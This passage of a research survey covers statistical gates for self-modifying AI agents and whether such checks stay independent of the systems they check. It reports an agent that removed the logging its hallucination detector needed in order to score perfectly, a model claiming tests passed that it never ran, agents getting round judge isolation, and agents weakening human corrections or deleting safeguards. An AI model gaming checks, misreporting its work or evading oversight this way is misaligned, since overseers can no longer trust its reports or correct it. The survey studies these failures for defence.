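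Proving constants for language models is an open problem. Scrivens derives a formula for them, and the published radii allow about 3.5 training steps at GPT-2's size and 2.3 at Qwen's. But these radii appear to omit how much later layers amplify a change, which the derivation includes.

### Harms that have a margin

A ball verifier works only if harm can be measured against a threshold and the measured quantity changes gradually as the weights change. Physical limits often meet these conditions, because an engineer can state how close a robot arm may come to a person or how much force it may apply, and physics limits how quickly distance and force change. The average error on a fixed set of examples also meets them, but it is rarely the harm people are worried about.

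A count of failed prompts doesn't fit because it jumps from zero to one. One could replace it with the probability that the model gives a forbidden answer to each prompt, which changes gradually. A guarantee that this probability stays below one in a million would be useful, but it would cover only the prompts on the list.

The deletion tool has no obvious margin, because whether it destroys a customer's records depends on which database the customer connected. Changes to prompts, tools and code also have no natural measure of distance, since altering one character in a file path can send a write to the wrong directory. Scrivens notes that the impossibility theorem may not apply directly to discrete changes either. For most harness changes, then, neither the theorem nor the proposed escape applies as stated, but the trade-off between f and a remains wherever the test scores of safe and unsafe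 changes overlap.

### Improvements that undermine learning

Scrivens treats each proposal as a separate test. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study how a series of apparently good changes can leave a system unable to learn reliably from data. Their peer-reviewed paper, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a learner that separates two kinds of points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. The learner may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its utility, for instance its fit to the examples it has seen. With 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, including random ones. The learner can reach that degree through steps that each look like an improvement, but a perfect fit is then no evidence that it will do well on the next example.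 They call this conflict the utility-learning tension, and suggest that a coding agent can fall into it by repeatedly editing itself to pass a visible set of tests.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee of reliable learning if and only if all the predictors it could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures the capacity of a family of predictors as the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way. Learning is reliable in this sense if a known amount of data brings the learner close to the best predictor in its family, with high probability, whatever distribution the data come from. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough. An agent that holds only one predictor at a time has a VC dimension of zero at every step, but if it can switch to any predictor, its reachable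 family has an infinite VC dimension.

The stronger claim, that utility-seeking changes will destroy learnability, also assumes that some change that raises capacity without worsening the fit is always available, and that the agent's utility includes an explicit bonus for capacity. Few designers would add such a bonus on purpose. Without it, learnability could still be lost wherever nothing limits capacity growth, but the proof doesn't show that it will be.

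The proposed remedy has two gates. The first accepts a change only if the error on separate validation data falls by more than 2ε + τ, where ε allows for chance and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The second requires the new version to stay within a family of predictors that is fixed in advance and has VC dimension at most K. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. The system can reuse the same validation data for every decision because ε accounts for every predictor in the family. Wei and colleagues' bound, by contrast, required fresh tasks in each round.

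The allowance ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If the unstated constant is 1, K is 100 and δ is 5%, then 10,000 examples give an ε of about 10 percentage points, and a candidate must improve by more than 20 points. With a million examples, it must improve by about 2 points. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for a large language model the allowance would exceed any possible improvement. Wang and colleagues recognise that deep learning often works far better than these worst-case bounds predict. They also have no reliable way yet to calculate the capacity of an agent that changes its tools, memory and code together.

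The first gate also limits how many changes the system can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest achievable error is 10% and τ is one percentage point, at most 20 changes can pass. Scrivens's requirement of endless accepted changes therefore can't mean endless improvements of a fixed size on a score with a maximum.

The guarantee assumes that all data come from one unchanging distribution, which is unlikely for an agent whose actions affect the data it sees next. It also requires that the agent can't weaken the gates, or that every change to them provably preserves the capacity limit. Wang and colleagues say they have not fully solved the problem of how to protect the gates themselves.

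A capacity limit also does not stop a system from losing abilities it needs. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes agents that keep performing well while human corrections have less and less effect on them. For example, an agent might change its update rule to give corrections less weight because they lower its reward. The paper supports this mechanism with a small synthetic study and does not claim to have validated it on deployed systems. A gate that measured only the score on ordinary tasks could accept such a change if that score stayed the same or improved.

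## Experiments on gates that test whether a change is an improvement

Most self-modifying agents use a greedy gate, which accepts any change that raises the score, and they score every candidate on the same small set of test tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares such an agent to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. Over hundreds of decisions, the gate accepts many useless changes that scored higher by luck.

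### How a greedy gate accepts noise

Test scores vary by chance for two reasons. The tasks are only a sample, so a change that helps on these 40 may hurt on others. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same version can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent overall, but the two get different results on eight of 40 test tasks, each equally likely to favour either version. The scores tie 27% of the time, and the candidate scores higher 36% of the time. *Masked Erosion* (2026) gives the general formula for the second figure, (1 − π)/2, where π is the probability of a tie. If 200 such candidates each faced fresh tasks, a greedy gate would accept about 73.

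A larger test set raises the chance of accepting an equally good candidate towards 50%, because ties become rarer. But it also shrinks the random error in a score, so clearly worse candidates stop getting through.

### The winner's curse

Many systems generate several candidates at once and keep the one with the highest score. That candidate is probably luckier than the others, so its measured gain overstates its true gain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate its size. If K candidates are equally good, the best score overstates the winner's gain by an average of

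κ × e,

where e is the random error specific to each candidate's score, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve (1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16).

For example, suppose each rewrite of an instruction changes the result on 10% of tasks, and the rewrites share half of their error variance because they are all compared with the same current instruction. With 16 test tasks, e, the standard deviation of the error they don't share, is about 5.6 percentage points. If none of the rewrites is a real improvement, the best of four will still seem to gain nearly six points on average, and the best of 16 nearly ten. With 256 tasks, the best of four will seem to gain only 1.4 points.

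Accepting a change only when it scores higher adds to the bias, even when there is only one candidate. If a change really lowers accuracy by five points and the measurement has a standard error of five points, it passes a greedy gate about 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain averages 2.6 points.

Hu and Tang then let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking requests and solving school maths problems. The model produced four rewrites in each round, and the researchers used the same test tasks throughout the run. They measured true accuracy on a separate set of 600 tasks. In the exploratory runs, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later ones improved on the instructions in use at the time.

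The main study tested hypotheses written down in advance, with eight runs for each condition. With 16 test tasks, greedy runs ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their true accuracy. With 256 tasks, the difference was one to five points. GEPA, a widely known program that searches for better instructions, showed the same bias. With 16 validation tasks, it measured a gain of 38.8 points on question classification when the real gain was 19.2. On maths, it measured a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse.

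One way to correct the reported gain is to score the first and current versions on 64 tasks that the system has never used for selection. In Hu and Tang's runs, this removed the average bias and took only about a tenth of the evaluation budget. Single estimates were still off by about six points, so the audit can show that a large gain is illusory but can't confirm that a small one is real.

### How PACE tests a candidate

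PACE replaces the comparison of two averages with a betting game. The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and ignores every task that both solve or both fail. The wealth starts at 1. Each task that only the candidate solves multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each task that only the incumbent solves multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

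Eight straight wins are enough, because they bring the wealth to 25.6, while seven bring it only to 17.1. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins. A greedy gate would accept a record of five wins and three losses, but that record leaves the wealth at 0.95, slightly below its starting value.

The number 20 comes from the 5% error limit, by an argument known as Ville's inequality. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss. Since the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, the expected wealth never rises above 1. At most 5% of such candidates can therefore reach 20, because a larger share would by itself bring the expected wealth above 1.

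Stopping early doesn't invalidate the test because no rule for when to leave a fair game can make it profitable. For a useless candidate, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the gate checks. An ordinary significance test limits the error rate only for a single check at a sample size chosen in advance. If a gate instead ran a one-sided 5% test after every task on which the versions disagreed, and accepted the candidate at the first significant result, it would accept about 10% of useless candidates within the first 18 disagreements, and the error rate would keep growing.

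Because its bet is fixed at 50% of the wealth, PACE can reject a real improvement however many tasks it runs. A loss halves the wealth, and it takes about 1.7 wins to recover, so the wealth tends to shrink if the candidate wins less than 63% of the disagreements. For example, a candidate that changes the result on 20% of tasks and wins 60% of those has a true gain of four points, but PACE will probably never accept it. With a bet of 20%, the gate would probably accept it eventually, after roughly 150 disagreements, or 750 tasks.

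### PACE on small Qwen models

ZayxShawn tested the gate on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Another language model proposed edits to their prompts, and the gate accepted or rejected each edit based on results from 40 school maths problems. In a separate audit with 120 fresh problems, an acceptance counted as false if accuracy did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. The greedy gate accepted about three changes per run. With a model of 1.5 billion weights, 42% of them were false and 33% harmful, and with a model of 3 billion, 30% were false and 10% harmful. PACE accepted only the planted improvement in each of the five runs at both sizes, and used about 18% fewer evaluations. With the smaller model, both gates reached the same final accuracy. With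 the larger model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy gate 54, but the greedy results varied so much that five runs are too few to establish the difference.

PACE's 0% error rate in this experiment is based on ten acceptances, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The planted improvement was also easy to detect, and a simple paired test with a fixed number of tasks did equally well. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault worth 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of those points on average. The greedy gate recovered all 18, but 17% of its acceptances were harmful.

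In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers had their usual randomness. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit judged 72 to 100% of them to be false improvements. PACE accepted fewer than one per run. Under the greedy gate, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy and the largest lost none. Hu and Tang saw similar damage in their exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered ones, where greedy runs on banking requests lost only 0.6 points, within the margin of error. A greedy gate therefore reliably accepts useless changes, but it is less clear how often those changes together cause a real loss.

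### Three ways to limit errors over many decisions

PACE limits the chance of error in each decision. If an agent proposes 200 useless changes, a 5% limit still allows an average of ten to be accepted. ZayxShawn tried adding a correction for multiple tests but dropped it because it sometimes rejected the planted improvement.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. Every test in their framework, SGM, uses up part of a fixed error budget, whether or not the candidate passes. A run of 200 tests could divide a 5% budget equally, leaving 0.025% for each. With PACE's bets, a candidate would then have to reach a wealth of 4,000, or 21 straight wins. If the length of the run is unknown, the k-th test can receive 5%/(k(k + 1)), because these amounts never add up to more than 5%. The first test then requires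 ten straight wins and the 200th requires 34.

The third approach limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses it in a gate called TRUST. Each acceptance makes later tests easier to pass, since one error among ten acceptances is a smaller share than one among two. A language model also reads the history of the run and assigns more of the error budget to candidates that look promising. Because it does this before the test, poor assignments can waste the budget but can't break the guarantee.

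TRUST also defines a bad change more loosely. In the main experiments, a change counts as bad for the guarantee only if it lowers the true score by at least ten points, and the limit on the share of bad changes is 30%.

| Gate | What counts as an error | Limit | What the limit allows for 200 useless candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Accepting a change that brings no gain | 5% for each decision | Ten false acceptances on average |
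| SGM | Accepting a change that brings no gain | 5% for the whole run | A 5% chance of one or more false acceptances |
| TRUST | Accepting a change that loses ten points or more | 30% of accepted changes, on average | Any number, if each loses less than ten points |

If all 200 candidates lost ten points or more, every acceptance would be an error, and TRUST's limit would mean at most a 30% chance of accepting any of them. The limit is weaker when good changes are also available. In a run with ten acceptances, three of the accepted changes could each lose ten points, and the run would still be typical of a gate that meets the limit.

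### What a limit on the whole run costs

Wu and colleagues tested SGM on a numerical problem small enough that the true effect of every change could be known. The system adjusted the number of steps it used to approximate 36 integrals, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A gate that judged candidates on only eight tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs, and each of those runs included a harmful change. SGM made none, so its true rate is probably below 0.2%. Its final success rate was also slightly higher (77.7% compared with 75.8%), but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations.

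A gate with a 5% limit per decision also made no errors on this problem and needed fewer evaluations than SGM. When Wu and colleagues required more precise integrals, even the eight-task gate made no errors, so the extra testing brought no benefit.

The two limits did give different results in simulations with artificial data, where at least one false acceptance occurred in 0.15 to 0.20% of SGM runs and in 3.35 to 3.95% of runs with the per-decision limit. However, almost all of the difference came from changes with no effect, which do little damage beyond unnecessary churn. SGM ended with lower performance in all four simulations because it also rejected more of the useful changes. A small but real improvement had a 29% chance of acceptance at a 5% error limit and less than a 5% chance at the limit for the tenth test. Even an ideal test with the same 512 observations would have accepted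 it no more than 15% of the time at that limit.

This resembles the trade-off in Scrivens's theorems. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence available to each test has a fixed maximum strength and the tests' error limits add up to a finite total, the expected number of accepted changes is finite. As in Scrivens's theorems, giving later candidates more evidence can avoid this result.

SGM has also controlled a real training process, though only for two decisions. In each round, a simple program continued an image classifier's training at three preset learning rates and chose the version most accurate on development data as the candidate. The gate then compared the candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 randomly drawn images. It accepted the first candidate, which raised accuracy on separate audit images from 65.4% to 77.4%. It rejected the second, which had gained 0.43 points on development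 data, because the gain disappeared in the larger test. These two decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but they are too few to measure its error rate.

### TRUST and the improvements that gates miss

Gao and colleagues compared the gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They ran each combination of gate, model and benchmark five times, with 30 rounds, 200 validation tasks and 300 separate test tasks per run. They counted every accepted change that failed to raise the true score as an error, which is a stricter criterion than the one in TRUST's guarantee. The table averages their results over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

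| Gate | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Improving candidates that the gate accepted | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14.3% | 24.8 |
| SGM with Hoeffding's bound | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |

TRUST reduced the share of accepted changes that were useless or harmful from 45.59% to 2.78%. It also rejected about 86% of the candidates that would have improved the system, and PACE rejected about 92%. Both gates' final gains were still close to the greedy gate's, probably because a few large changes provided most of the benefit and were easy to detect.

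SGM accepted only three changes across all 30 runs, and another version with a different bound accepted none. The validation set was probably too small for such a strict limit. With a 5% error budget divided equally over 30 rounds, Hoeffding's bound requires a measured gain of more than 25 percentage points on 200 tasks.

TRUST's proof does not explain the 2.78% measured in the experiment. The proof covers only losses of ten points or more, and the greedy gate may rarely have accepted changes that harmful either. The greedy gate's largest drop from an earlier peak averaged about five points per run, compared with 0.05 points for TRUST. The formal guarantee offers little to an operator who cares about losses of two or three points, although the measured results are encouraging.

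### SAGE and tasks that used to work

Some gates also protect the tasks that the incumbent already solves. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that edit a document describing their skills. Like PACE, the gate counts wins and losses on individual tasks. It accepts a candidate only if wins outnumber losses when each loss has a weight of at least 1, an exact test finds that the balance of wins and losses is unlikely to be luck, and the candidate fails no more than a set share of the tasks that the incumbent solves. If a loss counts double, the test checks whether the candidate would win more than two thirds of the tasks on which the two versions' results differ.

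The experiment tested four models on five benchmarks, for a total of 20 settings. Wang and colleagues measured the share of already solved tasks that an accepted change broke. This share was lower with SAGE than with the greedy gate in 19 settings and equal in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on questions about office documents, SAGE reduced it from 42.8% to zero. On a search benchmark, where few tasks broke under the greedy gate, SAGE reduced it only from 4.8% to 3.7%.

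SAGE also had the highest final score in all 20 settings, with an average lead of 8.7 points over the greedy gate. Comparing the versions task by task accounted for 6.2 of those points. The results have no error ranges, so we can't tell how much the smaller differences depend on chance. Wang and colleagues say that their test limits the error for one fixed pair of versions but not over a whole run, because the gate keeps reusing the same validation tasks.

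### Whether stricter gates produce better systems

Gao et al. and Wang et al. each found that their own gate led to higher average scores. Hu and Tang, who were not proposing a new gate, did not find this in their pre-registered study. With 16 test tasks, a gate calibrated on pilot runs ended an average of 2.1 points below the greedy gate, and a gate that chose a candidate on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. On question classification, an ordinary paired test at the 5% level lowered the smaller model's score by 7.4 points and the larger model's by 12.3. The pre-registered comparison did not include PACE, TRUST or SAGE.

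The size of the test set probably explains much of the disagreement. On 16 tasks, the paired test can't accept a candidate with fewer than five wins, so even a candidate with no losses needs a measured gain of 31 points. PACE would require eight wins, or a gain of 50 points. Such gates reject most real improvements along with the noise, which is especially harmful at the start of a run, when the first rewrite usually helps. The greedy gate may also become stricter by accident when it reuses the same tasks, because an incumbent accepted on a lucky score keeps that score and later candidates have to beat it.

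With the greedy gate, enlarging the test set from 16 to 256 tasks raised the smaller model's true gain on question classification from 13.7 to 24.2 points. The larger set made no clear difference on maths, where no gate produced much gain. There is therefore good evidence that statistical gates accept fewer useless changes, but not yet that they generally produce a better system than a greedy gate.

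### When the test data are not fresh

PACE's coin-flip argument depends on the assumption that a useless candidate has no advantage on the particular tasks in the test. A proposer that has seen those tasks can break this assumption. For example, it could learn which eight of the 40 tasks the incumbent failed and write the answers into the prompt. The candidate would then win eight times in a row and PACE would accept it, although it is no better on any new task.

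Choosing the best of several candidates before the test also weakens the limit. If four useless candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the best one can have up to a 20% chance of passing. Hu and Tang conclude that PACE's guarantee does not hold under either practice. ZayxShawn accepts that the proof covers one candidate at a time and relies on the experiments to show that the gate still works over a whole run.

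SGM avoids the problem by requiring new random draws after the system has finalized the candidate. The draws may come from the same pool each time, as with the image classifier, but the guarantee then covers accuracy only on that pool. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) also requires new reference data after each accepted change. An agent with only a few hundred labelled tasks will soon run out of new ones.

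TRUST allows tasks to be reused but assumes that the resulting bias stays within an allowance. With the published settings, this means that a change that truly loses ten points must still show an average loss of at least eight points on reused tasks. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right allowance from data, so operators have to guess it, even though the guarantee depends on it. In one setting, removing the allowance raised the share of accepted changes that brought no gain from 10% to 23%. Tripling it cut the share to zero but also made the final gain smaller.

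*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds that self-modifying agents also influence their own data and evaluator. SGM's guarantee therefore holds only if the agent can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget.

### Harm that the score does not measure

All of these limits concern the score the gate measures. The deletion tool from the earlier example raised the success rate on 400 tasks from 61% to 70%. If that came from 50 wins and 14 losses, PACE's wealth would end at about 39,000. This exceeds even the 4,000 required by the stricter version of SGM, so neither gate would have stopped the tool. Significance tests can also let an agent delete its own safeguards, as happened in the *Masked Erosion* experiments.

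Even when the score includes some harm, an average can hide it. If a solved task counts as 1 and anything else as 0, destroying a database lowers the score no more than a failed repair does. A candidate that solves ten more tasks in every hundred but destroys a database in one of every thousand would still score as a clear improvement. Wu and colleagues state that SGM does not limit such catastrophic losses. *Self-Harness* (2026), which accepts changes to an agent's harness if they don't lower its pass rates, calls for stronger gates where the stakes are higher.

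An operator can apply the same statistics to harm, for instance by counting the records lost in each trial and testing whether the candidate loses more than the incumbent. The earlier difficulties with rare events and unrealistic sandboxes remain.

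## Experiments on whether a check stays independent of the system it checks

A statistical gate can measure a score very precisely and still produce the wrong decision if the system has influenced the score. Adding test tasks doesn't help in that case, because it only reduces the statistical uncertainty in the score.

A check is independent of a system if the system can't edit the check, the check uses data the system hasn't seen, and the two make different errors. Each condition can fail on its own. For example, a system may have memorised the answers to a test it can't edit, and a reviewer with fresh data may be a copy of the same language model and miss the same errors.

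### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped Schmidhuber's requirement of a proof and used coding benchmarks to judge each change. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with frozen weights and a small Python program. The program gives the model one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent analyses the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a new agent.

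A new agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score mainly affects how often it is chosen as a parent, which also depends on how many children it already has. This lets the search continue through temporary drops in score. In the line that led to the best agent, the score fell below the parent's twice, and a gate that rejected any agent scoring worse than its parent would have blocked both steps.

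Testing happens in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, where agents make requested changes to existing software, each new agent first attempts ten tasks. If it shows basic editing ability, it attempts 50 more. Only agents that solve over 40% of these 60 tasks and rank among the top two in the archive attempt more, for a total of 200.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a multi-language programming benchmark, the success rate rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The winner's curse probably explains part of the difference between these two gains, since the first agent did about equally well on both sets.

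Much of the improvement was still real. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot exercises, about twice the first agent's rate, although it had never trained on them. The agent developed on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20%.

The agents could not change the model's weights, the rule for choosing parents or how the archive worked. They ran in a sandbox with time limits, and the researchers monitored the code changes and recorded every agent's ancestry. The paper is less clear about whether the agents could change any of the testing code. The main text limits self-modification to the agent's own Python code, while the ethics statement adds "evaluation harnesses".

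### The agent that removed its own logging

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model's tool use. When the model's input became very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

The researchers built a detector that relied on special markers, which the agent's code logged whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks, and the maximum score was 2.

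One agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, without solving the problem. It had removed the logging that the detector needed, despite an instruction not to change the markers. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the score didn't match the agent's behaviour and print the code change responsible, but they don't explain what first made them look. The agent with the second-highest score, 1.67, had reduced the fault without cheating, so a gate that chose the highest score would have preferred the agent that had disabled the detector.

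Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents during self-modification. They found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the code, but they give no counts. Hiding the code was not enough, because the agents could still edit the logs the detector read. The records a check uses therefore need the same protection as the check itself. The sandbox, rather than the agent, could have recorded the tool calls.

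### Keeping the check out of reach

*HERA* (2026), which optimizes an agent's harness, explicitly allows the optimizer to change prompts, memory, skills, control logic and the agent's own tools. It prohibits changes to the task specifications, the scoring rules, the division of the data into sets, the budget and the tools that connect the agent to its environment. Soni's pre-written tests similarly keep the system from choosing a target that suits its change.

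A fixed gate can still be predictable. Moser and colleagues warn that a proposer able to anticipate the gate's decisions may learn to satisfy the gate instead of improving the system. This is a reason to hide the test cases from the proposer as well as lock them.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the judge separate from language-model agents that write and improve control programs for robots. Each agent works in its own container, an isolated software environment. When its time runs out, the system freezes its program and passes it to the judge, which holds the scoring code and a set of starting positions that the agent has never seen. The program's own reports of success don't count towards its score. Some agents still got around this separation, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files. The separation therefore needs testing too, preferably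 by people who are trying to get around it.

### Systems that choose their own test cases

SEAR's experiments on real robots show how a system can influence the data a check uses without changing the check itself. The agents practised each task for up to 12 hours and had to reset the scene themselves after every attempt. On most tasks, practice ended early if the robot succeeded ten times in a row, which happened in six runs. A human operator then set up ten new scenes for each task. Of the six resulting programs, only one succeeded in all ten scenes, and two succeeded in only four.

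The agents had been practising on easy cases. In a task where the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position, only 10 of Claude Opus 5's 64 practice starts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. Ten successes in a row would normally imply a failure rate below about 26%, but only for starting positions like those in practice.

A more serious failure occurred in a simulated run, where the agent had no instructions or judge and had to work out for itself whether it had succeeded. In its first session, Opus 5 wrote a verifier to decide whether an object was in the right place and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Only three of those attempts had failed, and nothing moved in any of the three. The calibration therefore included no attempt in which something moved but ended up in the wrong place.

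The verifier reported success in 699 later trials and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent also used the verdict to decide when to stop, so 637 trials ended without another attempt to grasp the object. The agent had saved the verdict in memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

Three failures were too few to justify that trust. Even if they had been typical and the verifier had rejected all three, its false-acceptance rate could have been as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

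The run's success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two others with the same setup but without this verifier. Wang and colleagues warn that identical setups often produce very different results, so the verifier may not account for the whole gap. The 91% figure is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing the verdicts directly with what happened.

Mistakes like this can compound. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), which describes 123 rounds of automated skill discovery, explains that the evaluator selects each change and the accepted change becomes part of the environment for the next round. A proposer that exploits a flaw in the evaluator therefore builds on its earlier exploits.

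### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A second language model can review the changes that the first one writes, but the benefit depends on whether the two miss the same things. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes, and the gate rejects a change if either of them objects. If p is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss a bad change is

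p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes and their misses are independent, 1% of bad changes get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 5.5% (1% + 0.5 × 9%), and the second reviewer catches only 45% of the bad changes that get past the first, instead of 90%.

Adding more reviewers may not help much. Two reviewers' misses would have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, about 5.3% of bad changes fooled every reviewer and each reviewer independently missed 5% of the rest. A third reviewer would then lower the joint miss rate only from 5.5% to 5.3%, and a hundred more could not lower it below 5.3%.

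Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A reviewer from another supplier may also add less variety than it seems to. One Google model and one model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

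These percentages show that the independence assumption is unsafe, but they can't directly replace ρ in the formula. They describe only cases where both models failed, and most of the data come from multiple-choice questions, where many models can pick the same plausible wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade other models. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong. If a self-modifying system became more capable than a fixed model judge, the judge might start to reject the system's best changes.

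How a gate combines opinions also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so models with the correct answer were sometimes outvoted.

A gate that rejects a change when any one of several reviewers objects can catch more errors than a single reviewer would. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when any reviewer can block a change. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information. A reviewer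 of a code change would see deleted lines, but might still overlook a precaution that the proposer never wrote.

Even a second review by the same model can help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that findings from reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, so nearly half appeared in only one review, though some of those may have been false alarms.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer also needs a separate statement of what the code should do, because otherwise the reviewer can only check the code against itself. The paper argues for this claim rather than measuring it, but the deletion tool is a good example. Its code correctly deletes every record older than a day, and a reviewer would have little reason to object without a written rule that the tool must never touch customers' records. A human reviewer might know about such a rule and probably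 has different blind spots from a model's, but people can review only a limited number of changes.

### Gates that are still there but no longer work

A gate can also stop protecting a system without any change to the gate's code. Kumar, Talreja and Jha make this point in the title of a 2026 workshop paper, "Gate presence is not a safety invariant", which *Masked Erosion* cites. An invariant is a property that stays true through every change. They propose "semantic floors" for agents that edit their own harness. The name implies a minimum for what a gate must do.

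*Bounded Loops* (2026) gives examples of gates that would fail any reasonable minimum standard. One was supposed to confirm that an agent had repaired a set of financial transactions that didn't balance. It checked that the total difference was zero and that every transaction had a category, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. Another gate checked legal citations only if they came from a series of court reports listed in a reference file, and passed all others unchecked. If a self-modifying agent could remove entries from that file, it could weaken the gate without editing the gate's code.

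One way to enforce a floor is to keep a fixed collection of good and bad changes and run them through the gate after every modification of the system. If the gate accepts a bad change that it used to reject, its behaviour has fallen below the floor. The choice of bad changes matters, as *RoboDx* (2026), a study of repairs to robot software, found when it tested its own verifier, which accepted all 592 correct repairs and rejected all 1,480 wrong ones. Every wrong repair had left the original fault in place, so the verifier only needed to recognise that fault to reject them all.

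The researchers then added wrong edits to code that already contained the correct repair. Of the edits the verifier accepted, they inspected 132 that were random or changed the wrong part of the software. Most had no effect on the robot, but two broke a written requirement. In both cases, the robot reached its goal but spun in place instead of stopping. The verifier missed this because it measured only forward speed.

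Known good examples expose the opposite error, which is rejecting correct work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that tests written by language models rejected 58 to 92% of correct programs. Among the test suites that accepted one program already known to be correct, the rate was 5% or less. This screening kept 20 to 39% of the suites written by Qwen models and 7 to 10% of those written by Llama models. SEAR's verifier accepted too much, so the useful examples there would have been failures of many different kinds.

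An outside reference can also help repair a faulty check. In *OpenComputer* (2026), automated checkers disagreed with a reference evaluation on 159 of 450 simple computer tasks. The checkers were at fault in 76 of these cases, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of them. Agreement with human judgments rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The procedure can't correct a mistake that the reference shares with the checker, so the reference needs to be as independent as the gate does.

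A fixed collection covers only the failures that someone thought to include. A behavioural test can also miss the deletion of a redundant safeguard if another still prevents the harm. The same safety text can have different effects with different models, so *Masked Erosion* recommends auditing the harness again whenever the underlying model changes.

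## Experiments on safety lost through changes that pass the gate

Even an independent and statistically careful gate can let a system become less safe, because a change can pass every test and still remove protection that the system will need later. *Masked Erosion*, the most detailed experiment on this problem, follows agents that lose their safeguards one at a time while the gate detects nothing wrong.

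### Safeguards that cover for one another

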